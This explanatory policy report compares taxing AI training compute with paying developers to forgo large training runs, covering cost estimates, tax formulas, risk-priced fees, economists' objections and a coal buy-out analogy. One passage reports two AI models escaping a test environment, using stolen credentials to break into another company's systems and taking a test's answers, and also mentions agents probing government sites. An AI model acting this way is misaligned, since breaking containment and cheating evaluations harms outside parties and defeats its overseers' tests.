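# Paying AI developers to forgo large training runs compared with taxing compute

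## Large training runs, the risk to others, and the two instruments

A government that thinks the largest AI training runs put outsiders at risk can discourage them with a compute tax or an abstention payment. A compute tax charges developers for the computing power they use, which makes every run more expensive. An abstention payment goes to developers who agree not to go ahead with a run, much as some governments pay farmers to leave fields unplanted. Under both instruments, developers still decide whether to train, which they could not do under a ban, and officials need a quantity they can measure.

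### What a training run is and what it costs

Before a chatbot can answer anything, its developer has to train the underlying model, which means running a program over a vast body of text until the model has picked up the patterns in it. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially extends one. Compute is the computing power used along the way. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one specialised processor working for one hour. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, use FLOP for the size of a run and FLOPS for the capacity of the machine.)

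A recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 operations on hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, the run would take about 400 million years.

A "large" training run here means one at or near the biggest scale of its time. The term has to be relative because that scale keeps rising. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4's training run was very large for 2023, but Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could have done it more than 20 times in a month. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out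 in February 2025, and on current trends there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI has published a fairly complete estimate for one large run, the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI released in July 2025. It estimates that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which would take 200,000 of those chips about seven weeks. It also estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about 750 million litres of water, produced emissions equal to about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide, and cost $490 million.

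Anyone who knows the FLOP can get a rough price for other runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On their reference chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP then costs between about $120 million and about $560 million. The whole range comes from utilisation and price, which outsiders have to guess.

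They often have to guess the FLOP as well. Epoch AI's Grok 4 figures rest on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI marks its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives no number for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When developers publish too little, it sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. It checked that method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is tolerable in research but far too large for calculating a tax, so a government would need the figures from the developer or from whoever supplies the chips.

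The $490 million also covers only the final run, which produces the model the company releases. Developers also spend compute beforehand on smaller trial runs, artificial training data, and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 percent. A law on "training" therefore has to specify whether experiments count. Compute budgets have since grown considerably. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though that also covers answering users' questions.

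### Why part of the risk is external

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside a deal and isn't included in the price. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) trace the classic example, factory smoke, to the economist Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920. Suppose an extra shift earns a factory owner $100, but its soot costs the neighbours $150 in laundry and doctors' bills. The owner runs the shift because he pays none of the $150. If he had to bear that cost himself, which economists call internalising it, he would not run the shift.

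The external risk of a training run is the expected harm (severity multiplied by probability) to people other than the developer and its customers. Faivre and Cen list many harms that might count, including higher power and water bills, lost jobs, misinformation, discrimination, leaked personal data, cyberattacks and catastrophe. These harms arise at different points, which matters for any instrument aimed at training.

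Some harms to others come from the computation itself. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked near the Memphis data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, after the company installed gas turbines there. The effect on electricity prices is less clear. Faivre and Cen treat rising bills as a strong candidate for an externality, while Ostrovsky points out that states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. In early 2026, wholesale prices jumped 76 percent in parts of the eastern and midwestern United States. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that jump to data centres, though analysts still argue over that figure. These harms are a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous, and a charge on electricity or emissions would target them more directly than a charge on FLOP.

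People worry about *large* runs in particular because of the harm the finished model could do. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt such runs, name mass disinformation, cyberattacks, faster development of biological and chemical weapons, economic upheaval, a gradual loss of human agency and, at the extreme, a permanent loss of human control over AI.

One of these harms occurred recently and is well documented. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. There they took the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its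 own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Hugging Face had no part in the test but still had to deal with some of its consequences. Because the break-in happened after the models were made, a tax on training could have prevented it only by stopping OpenAI from making those models or from making them so capable.

Developers bear some of the risk themselves, through lost trust and time. OpenAI halted development of its models after the July disclosure and paused training again in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The external part of the risk is what remains after the developer accounts for its own losses.

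The size of that remainder depends mostly on the catastrophic items, about which people disagree by orders of magnitude. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Nolan reports that more than 1,200 employees of the main AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means of slowing development in case the need arises. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. President Trump thinks the fears are overblown and has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the possible externalities but call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". A tax on smoke can be based initially on laundry bills, but there is no comparable record for the loss of human control.

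### The two instruments defined

Under a compute tax, the developer pays the government a set rate for each unit of compute used for training. The law also has to name a taxpayer, which need not be the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so the cloud companies are the natural choice to measure how much compute is used.

A compute tax charged per chip-hour falls on chips that sit idle between jobs, while one charged per FLOP does not. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. If both count as training, a chip-hour tax therefore falls more heavily on experiments, per operation, than a FLOP tax would.

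A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm that an activity does to others. If officials put the external risk of a 10^26-FLOP run at a hypothetical $200 million and thought the risk rose in proportion to compute, the rate would be $2 per 10^18 FLOP. A real figure would depend on how the dispute just described is resolved. A compute tax need not be Pigouvian, and the plans from American senators that Faivre and Cen review have other aims, such as a public wealth fund or support for workers.

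Under an abstention payment, the government instead pays a developer to forgo or delay a training run that it could lawfully carry out. If the law already forbade the run, there would be nothing to buy. The government pays for the gap between the compute the developer used and its baseline, which is the compute officials assume it would have used without the payment. Unlike a tax collector, who measures computation that took place, these officials have to estimate the baseline from business plans, chip contracts and past behaviour, in an industry that rarely discloses how it divides its compute. Additionality is the extent to which a payment changes what would have happened anyway, so paying for a run the developer had already dropped provides none.

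### Forgoing, delaying and shrinking a run

A developer can respond to either instrument by giving a run up, by putting it off, or by making it smaller.

A developer that gives up a run loses the model and whatever profit it would have brought, including any lead over rivals. It keeps the chips, which can go to other work or to other companies; SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. The loss also depends on timing. According to 2024 figures for OpenAI, about nine-tenths of its spending on research compute went to something other than the final runs. A company that cancels just before a final run has already paid for most of the research behind it, though it keeps what it learned.

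A developer that delays a training run loses months of sales and much of its position relative to competitors. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run that is postponed by a year and not enlarged will start at about a fifth of the frontier's scale. But the later run is cheaper, because the developer gets better methods and more computation per dollar. Epoch AI includes this trade-off in its estimate of how long a training run can sensibly last, using trends in algorithms, hardware prices and budgets.

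Shrinking a training run makes the model somewhat less capable, but it is hard for outsiders to tell by how much. Developers sometimes shrink runs on their own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, probably because market pressure left no time to scale up its newer training methods. The total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher. If a government had been paying for smaller final runs that year, it could have paid OpenAI for something the company would have done anyway.

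Under a flat compute tax, a developer that forgoes a training run saves the whole tax and one that shrinks the run saves a proportionate part, but one that delays the run owes the same tax later. A government that wants delay in particular has to let the tax rate fall over time or write a payment contract that specifies dates.

### Where the two approaches part

Supporters of a tax and supporters of payments can agree on everything so far, including that the risk is real. They would still disagree about whether a dollar charged for training deters a developer as much as a dollar offered for abstaining. They would also disagree about whether developers have a legal or moral right to train, which the public must buy out, or the public has a right not to be put at risk. A third question is whether developers would inflate their plans, or threaten runs they never meant to carry out, in order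 to be paid for dropping them.

Both sides face two more questions. The first is whether compute tracks risk closely enough for any price on it to work, or whether a legal limit would work better. The second concerns everyone outside the bargain. Training might move to a country or method that the instrument does not cover, which economists call leakage. A developer might also refuse an offer because its rivals have accepted theirs, which makes refusing more valuable.

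## The case for taxing training compute, and the case against

The Pigouvian case for taxing training compute is that whoever creates the external risk should pay for it, and supporters add several practical arguments.

One advantage of taxing compute is that nobody has to negotiate. Officials publish a rate, and each company decides which runs to give up, since it knows far more than they do about what its next model might earn. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can put a price on a measurable activity without telling engineers how to build a model. Companies already file tax returns, and tax offices already have auditors, enforcement powers and records on many AI firms. These existing systems help most with items in a company's accounts, such as spending on cloud services. FLOP do not appear there, so auditors would have to learn to check a new kind of record.

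A tax also collects money before any harm occurs. Victims of an ordinary accident can sue, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that neither developers nor their insurers could pay for the worst AI disasters. Lawyers call a party that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. A company that can lose only what it owns has little reason to worry about damages beyond that amount, but a tax due before a training run affects its decision about the run.

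Supporters also want the revenue, mainly for oversight. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for the federal centre that works on AI standards. A single hypothetical charge of $200 million would cover that $55 million more than three times. The statute would have to reserve the money for oversight, because otherwise Congress could spend it on anything. The fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation by the Food and Drug Administration are a precedent.

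In the United States, a tax may also be easier to pass than a safety law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the Senate, which is enough for reconciliation but not to overcome a filibuster. The president could still veto the bill. Senate rules also bar reconciliation bills from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim, and opponents could use this rule to challenge a tax meant mainly to stop training runs.

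### How to calculate the charge

The plainest design is a flat rate on compute above a threshold:

tax = rate × (FLOP used − threshold), with nothing due below the threshold

Suppose a tax of $2 per 10^18 FLOP applies only to compute above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer would owe $400 million for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and $2 million for a run 1 percent over the threshold. If the tax instead applied to the whole run once it crossed the threshold, the developer would owe $202 million for the second run and would have a strong incentive to stop at the threshold.

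The flat rate on the excess avoids that jump but creates another loophole. A developer could divide a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP into three stages, report each as a separate run and owe nothing. The tax therefore has to apply to the total compute used to train a model across all stages, including the compute used to train any older model it builds on.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training budgets grow. Legislators could instead tie it to the size of the largest current model, so that only developers near the frontier pay. That makes sense if the first company to reach a new scale adds much more danger than those that follow. Someone worried about more people getting dangerous models would want the threshold to stay fixed.

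Another design, a data tax, looks at the size of the model and the amount of training data instead of counting operations. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model that training sets. The formula has two steps:

charge = γ × parameters × bytes of data − allowance, or zero if that is negative

tax = charge after training − charge before training

The constant γ is a price in dollars and can differ between text and images. The allowance exempts small models from the tax. Because of the subtraction, a company that trains an existing model further pays only for the compute it adds.

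If the government wanted to collect $1 billion on a language model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, and set the allowance at zero, the price γ would have to be about $1.27 × 10^-16. At that price, the tax on a program that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would be 73 cents. A flat fee per byte would tax medical imaging and genetics much more heavily, since both use a lot of data in models that pose no comparable danger.

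A tax on training data comes close to a compute tax for the basic training of an ordinary language model, because the FLOP needed are roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). But a data tax would largely miss the extra compute used when a developer runs the same data through the model again, or has the model practise on tasks and learn from its own attempts, because neither adds much to the dataset.

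Counting the data is also hard. The training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, is often given as 45 terabytes. Faivre and Cen put it at about 240 billion distinct tokens, or about one terabyte of text. The larger figure appears to describe raw web text before filtering. If the law counted only the filtered text, the $1 billion tax would fall to a little over $20 million.

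The government could also make the charge rise faster than model size, so that small models pay almost nothing and the largest ones become unaffordable. This works only if officials know which size is dangerous. Suppose they set a prohibitive charge of $1 trillion at that size, and a new technique then produces the same abilities with half the parameters. A charge proportional to the number of parameters would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a steeply rising one could fall to $1 million.

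### Trout's fee priced by risk

Trout proposes pricing the risk itself by requiring any developer training above a threshold to pay a fee for each run. In return, the government would insure the developer against disasters that no private insurer can cover. Trout calls this scheme "from another angle, a Pigouvian tax".

A tax on training runs could be based on effective compute, which is FLOP multiplied by a factor for how efficient training methods have become. If methods are three times as efficient as in the reference year, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26. Under a tax on raw FLOP, a developer whose methods kept improving could build the same model for a smaller charge each year.

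To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. In the simplest version, the fee is the damage multiplied by the probability. If the agency estimated a disaster's damage at $1 trillion and the experts gave a run a 0.02 percent chance of causing it, the fee would be $200 million. The experts would update their estimates regularly, perhaps once a year, and the fee scale would stay fixed in between.

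Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which the experts give their own answer and also predict what the others will say. The government pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most of the others to be honest then does best by answering honestly. Trout would make sure that most respondents are independent experts, and he suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

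That last step removes a developer's incentive to lie about its own risk, but it could still gain by exaggerating to raise its rivals' fees. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion, but these would not stop a company acting alone. He also says the method needs more testing, though the studies so far fit the theory.

His criticism of an older scheme also applies to plain compute taxes. The US government used to charge nuclear plants for a similar guarantee by multiplying their maximum power output by a fixed number. Once an operator had chosen the size of its plant, it could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. A developer likewise cannot lower a flat FLOP tax by improving its security or testing more carefully.

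Trout's proposal may not fully avoid this problem. He mentions individualised fees, but he also recommends making the fee a function of effective compute, and his sample survey question is only about a model's compute. If every developer at a given scale pays the same fee, a careful one gains only when the experts lower their estimates for everybody in the next survey. As a partial remedy, Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions, giving more to projects with many backers.

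### Catastrophic risk as a ground for taxation

Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the possible reasons to tax, and note that the danger extends to future generations. They add that the possibility of catastrophe already harms society, through fear and through what people do in response to it. Officials could then base a tax on a harm that exists today, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure it, and it would shrink if people simply stopped worrying.

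For the risks of large models, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on windfall profits, meaning profits above some normal level, rather than a tax on compute. They favour it because it falls on the companies that gain most from building at this scale. They call thresholds based on training compute or model size "brittle", since companies would restructure to stay below them. They acknowledge that a windfall tax does not price particular harms.

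A windfall tax applies only to unusually large profits, so a developer could train the world's riskiest model and owe nothing if the model made no money. That is a serious drawback for a government that wants fewer dangerous runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). A windfall tax would apply to Nvidia or Microsoft long before it applied to these developers.

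Faivre and Cen's general advice also points towards taxing training. They recommend taxing early in the supply chain when the harm comes from production and cannot easily be undone, and their example is "the mere fact that a large model is being trained". They do not recommend any one tax. On their reasoning, a windfall tax suits a government that wants to share the gains from AI, while a government that wants to change what developers train needs something closer to a compute tax, even though its threshold is brittle.

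### What the 2026 proposals are for

Politicians and economists proposed many AI taxes in 2026, but few were meant to discourage large training runs. Most concerned money, jobs or electricity. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that people are debating which tax to adopt before settling what lawmakers want to achieve.

Several proposals would share the gains from AI or help workers who lose out. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make large AI companies hand over stock to a public fund. Sanders wants a 50 percent stake, according to Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and spend the money on creating jobs, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating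 AI tax proposals*. Other progressives have suggested a charge on each token, Fulton (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

Other proposals focus on data centres and the places around them. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax the energy data centres use, partly to offset household power bills, according to Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. In a white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden proposes a low single-digit percentage tax on data centre operators' gross receipts to support workers and communities. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

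Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes covers data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and general tax reform. He wants taxes to make companies pay their fair share, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit concentrations of power. None of the taxes is labelled a tax on training compute or catastrophic risk, although a few, such as a cloud computing tax, would raise the cost of training along with other costs.

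Members of Congress who worry about dangerous models have mostly turned to regulation. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that would require more reporting of safety incidents, along with audits of developers who use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no compute tax becoming law. On 3 December, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto miners pay for grid expansion* (2026) reports that the act requires owners of large computing sites to pay the full cost of the electric service they need, and that it names AI training alongside cryptocurrency mining. States may charge these sites more than that and pass the surplus to other customers. This will make some training more expensive, but the charge is based on the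 burden on the grid rather than on what a model can do.

The differences between these taxes matter a great deal when the aim is to reduce risk. Customers pay a token tax when they use a finished model, so it largely misses training, as Faivre and Cen note. It might discourage a large run by reducing what the developer expects to earn later, but it would collect nothing from a model that the developer keeps to itself. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, was unreleased.

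A tax on all data centre compute would fall on hospitals analysing scans and shops answering customers as well as on AI training, so a rate high enough to make a developer reconsider a frontier training run would burden a great deal of harmless computing. If the tax applied only to purchases of compute, large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres, so the law would have to cover internal use as well.

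### Objections to taxing an input

The economist Brian Albrecht makes the fullest case against these taxes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He starts from a standard result in public finance, due to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that governments should avoid taxing the things businesses use to make other things. Compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, so a tax on it raises costs in all of those industries and leaves less to redistribute. It is better to let businesses produce as efficiently as they can and tax what people finally consume. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Future tax policy*, similarly prefer taxes on final AI services to taxes on productive investment, though they think taxing the resources that very advanced AI systems accumulate may eventually become desirable.

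Albrecht adds a second result, associated with Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, against taxing capital. Data centres are capital, so if investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax will lead them to build fewer data centres, and workers will bear much of the tax through lower wages.

These are strong arguments against taxing compute to raise revenue. But both results are about how to raise money with the least damage to the economy, and they don't cover inputs that harm outsiders. A government that taxes a poisonous chemical wants factories to use less of it. Albrecht accepts this principle, saying that the right corrective tax equals the external damage. His disagreement with a risk-based tax is about whether compute does any damage on balance.

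Albrecht thinks Pigou's reasoning may support a subsidy instead of a tax. Companies that train models or make chips learn things that others can copy, and a technology with many uses leads to inventions that its makers never get paid for. A subsidy is justified if these benefits to outsiders exceed the harm. For example, if a run imposes $200 million of expected harm on outsiders and gives them $300 million of unpaid benefits, this reasoning implies a $100 million subsidy to the developer. Albrecht does not recommend subsidies, because he distrusts arguments from externalities in general and thinks they soon turn into assertions that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone.

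That objection also applies to a tax meant to reduce risk rather than raise revenue, so supporters have to answer it. Part of the answer is that rivals who learn from one company's run how to build a more capable model may also learn how to build a more dangerous one. Much of the work on Albrecht's list also needs far less compute than the largest training runs, so a government could exempt or even subsidise that work while taxing the runs it fears. Still, nobody has measured the spillovers from a frontier run, and any estimate of the net harm would have to include them. Albrecht's doubts do not show that the right tax rate is zero, however, since zero is also a guess if nobody can measure the net effect.

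His point about costs spreading through the economy also needs some adjustment for a tax on training alone. A developer pays such a tax once per model, however many customers use it, so the tax doesn't make each answer more expensive to produce. The damage comes mostly from models that developers make smaller, delay or never build.

A $200 million tax on a run of 10^26 FLOP would add about 36 to 167 percent to the cost of the final run, using Denain and Wu's range, but it equals 0.4 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. A company with that budget might well pay the tax and carry on, in which case the tax would do little harm to the economy but would also do little for safety.

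### Growth, jobs and competitiveness

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes compute taxes mainly because it thinks they would slow economic growth. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* cites official projections that US productivity will grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates often above 3 percent in the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap, so it argues that making AI more expensive would delay higher incomes.

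ITIF does not discuss catastrophic risk, but its argument still counts against a tax meant to reduce that risk, because people lose the benefits of a better model when the developer doesn't train it. A Pigouvian tax already allows for much of this loss, because customers pay for the benefits they receive and the developer considers that income when it decides whether to train. If a run would earn $1 billion more than it costs, a $200 million tax won't stop it. The developer doesn't consider benefits that nobody pays it for, which are Albrecht's spillovers.

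ITIF's other domestic objections concern automation, so they mostly don't apply to a tax on the risk from large training runs. ITIF argues that AI will not shrink the tax base, since labour's share of national income would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year for revenue to fall, and that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. Both claims could be right without making a large training run any safer. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that any fixed AI tax policy is fragile because nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. A tax on risk doesn't depend on the answer, but it faces a similar problem because nobody knows how likely a disaster is.

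A compute tax that leads developers to cancel dangerous runs has worked even if it raises nothing, so Albrecht's complaint that it would raise little money is also a weak objection. But the more runs the tax deters, the less it collects, so supporters would need another way to pay for oversight if the policy succeeded.

Albrecht and ITIF both warn that a tax in the United States alone would send computing abroad. This competitiveness objection is stronger when the tax is meant to prevent a catastrophe than when it is meant to address local power bills. If a data centre moves to another country, its effect on local power bills moves with it. But a catastrophe caused by a model trained there could still harm people in the United States, and American officials would have less control over how the developer built the model.

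### Problems of definition and politics

Albrecht also doubts that anyone could write the law. He asks whether it would cover a video game, a laptop running code or a phone correcting spelling, and predicts that every exemption will attract lobbyists. An official or expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* raises a similar problem with taxing tokens, which companies can divide and rearrange endlessly.

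A high threshold would exempt household devices such as laptops and phones, which come nowhere near 10^26 FLOP, and the tax would apply to a few dozen models. Lawmakers would find it harder to decide whether a low-precision operation, which chips can do faster, should count the same as a high-precision one, and how to treat the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Faivre and Cen worry that taxing all training would discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs. Some of that further training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a flat charge per FLOP would tax it like any other computation.

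The companies that owe the tax would have the money and expertise to shape these definitions, as Faivre and Cen warn, while the people who benefit from lower risk are scattered and mostly unaware of the details. A new tax would also favor existing developers because it would not apply to models they have already trained, while a newcomer would have to pay tax on the training it needs to catch up.

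Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, objects to designing taxes for "outlandish" AI scenarios. That is sensible advice for taxes meant to raise revenue, because a government can wait to see what happens to jobs and profits and then adjust its taxes. Waiting is less attractive when no later tax could repair the harm. But irreversible harm is also a problem for supporters of a tax. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as the price of permission and go on as before. If a developer pays in full and the run then goes badly wrong, the revenue won't undo the disaster.

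## The case for paying developers to forgo a run

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for paying AI developers to forgo training runs. The nearest proposals rely on orders, tests or fees. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the US government order companies to slow down, and mentions subsidies only as one of many alternatives. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop some of its work, and its competitors would stop related work too. Under *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), AI companies would pay rather than be paid. A voluntary body would help them share computing power and data, charge them a fee for the speed they gain, and spend the fees on safety research.

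The case for abstention payments therefore has to come from economics more generally, and the most useful model is a paper about coal.

### What a government could buy

A payment mainly buys the developer's consent. A developer facing a tax can lobby against the bill and then sue over its definitions, while one that signs a contract has accepted the contract's definitions and has much less to sue about. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly argues in *The Stockpile Solution* that if a government bought large amounts of fossil fuel and never used it, energy producers would have no reason to resist the policy and good reason to take part.

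Even if developers agreed to the payments, chip makers and cloud companies would still lobby against them, because they would lose business if developers trained less. Congress would also have to approve the money.

Unlike a request to stop, a payment also changes what a developer stands to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which players rush to deploy advanced AI even though they expect to lose money after accounting for the risk of disaster. It concludes that voluntary pause agreements probably won't work because they don't change the payoffs.

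Bargaining is easier with fewer parties. A government could never negotiate with every driver about exhaust fumes, but the worked example in AI Futures Project's proposals has only three frontier companies, so officials could write a separate contract for each, fitted to its chips and schedule.

A contract could also let auditors work inside the company and test models it hasn't released, while a tax office needs to know how much compute the company used. AI Futures Project wants auditors to have roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether computing reported as serving customers is producing training data. Congress could put the same powers into a tax law, but an agency may need new legislation to compel audits, while a company can grant access by signing a contract.

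Inspection may also help rivals hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Restraint is harder to sustain when each company can hide its progress for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. If the contract lets auditors tell competitors that a run has not happened, the government's payment also gives those competitors some reassurance.

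### Harstad's model: buying coal to leave it in the ground

Harstad's *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012) asks what a group of countries should do about climate change when other countries won't join them.

If the group taxed its own use of fuel, its people would burn less, the world price would fall, and countries outside the group would burn more. If the group instead dug up less fuel, the price would rise and outsiders would dig up more. Most estimates that Harstad cites put this leakage at 5 to 25 percent of the group's reduction. One long-run estimate goes as high as 130 percent, which would mean the policy increases total emissions.

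Harstad proposes that the group buy foreign deposits and leave them alone, starting with those that are barely worth exploiting. Suppose coal sells for $60 a ton, a certain mine can extract it for $57, and each ton does $20 of harm to the group. The owner gives up $3 of profit a ton by selling the mine, and the group avoids $20 of harm, so any price between $3 and $20 a ton leaves both better off. At that coal price, the group should buy every foreign mine with extraction costs between $40 and $60 a ton, including those that only became profitable because the policy raised the price.

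Once it owns those mines, the group can cut its own production without causing leakage. Foreign owners are already running their cheap mines, and the group now owns the next-cheapest ones they would otherwise have opened, so a small price rise doesn't lead them to mine more coal. The group no longer needs to tax fuel use at home, and buyers everywhere pay the same price. In the model, this is the best outcome for the world as a whole, even though some countries never join the group.

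Under Harstad's proposal, the group pays only the owners it cannot tax. Once it owns the right deposits, it can keep them in the ground with an ordinary extraction tax. The US government can already tax American developers, so his argument applies more directly to training runs abroad than to runs in the United States.

His other lesson, that barely profitable projects are cheap to stop, also applies in principle to domestic runs. If a developer expects to make $50 million from a run that imposes $200 million of expected harm on outsiders, both sides would gain from a deal at any price in between. But the abilities that make a model dangerous may also be what customers pay for, so the cheapest runs to stop could be the least dangerous. Coal is different, because a ton from a barely profitable mine can pollute as much as a ton from a rich one.

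The model also depends on deposits being physical things that nobody can copy. A rival with enough chips can carry out much the same planned training run that a developer was paid to forgo. Chips are more like deposits, since officials can count and lease them, but factories can make more. Harstad admits that coal has a version of this problem, because owners have a reason to look for more deposits if they can sell ones they would never have exploited. Developers could likewise invent runs to sell.

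### Four ways to pay

Suppose three developers each plan one large run, and the runs are worth $100 million, $300 million and $900 million to them after costs. A government could approach them in four ways.

In a fixed offer, officials publish a price for forgoing any run above a certain size, counting all stages of training together, for a set period such as the next 12 months. To qualify, a developer has to show that it has the chips and staff to carry out such a run. It then signs a contract and receives the money in instalments as auditors confirm that no such run has taken place. If it cheats, it pays the money back with a penalty.

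If the government offers each developer $400 million, the first two accept and the third trains anyway. The government then spends $800 million to stop two runs that their owners would have given up for a little over $400 million combined. To stop all three with a single published price, it would have to pay each developer at least $900 million, or $2.7 billion in total.

In a reverse auction, sellers compete to offer the lowest price. The government announces how many runs it wants to stop, each developer submits a sealed bid with the lowest payment it would accept, and the lowest bids win. If every winner receives the amount of the lowest losing bid, a developer with one run to sell gains nothing by exaggerating, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives.

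That rule works badly with three bidders, although having so few developers makes bargaining easy. To stop two runs, the government would pay each winner $900 million, the only losing bid, for a total of $1.8 billion. A price ceiling would limit the payments, but the three companies could also agree on their bids in advance.

An auction also fails to stop the run worth most to its developer, which may be the most dangerous. Officials could rank bids by cost per unit of risk avoided instead of cost per run. They would then need to estimate each run's risk, perhaps through the kind of expert survey Trout proposes for setting fees.

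The government could also lease a developer's chips for a fixed period and use them for other work, such as medical research or safety testing. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, leasing 200,000 chips for six months would cost between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion. That is more than the fixed offer in the example above, but taxpayers would get useful computing in return. The lease would also have to limit the developer's training on other machines, because AI companies rent capacity from one another.

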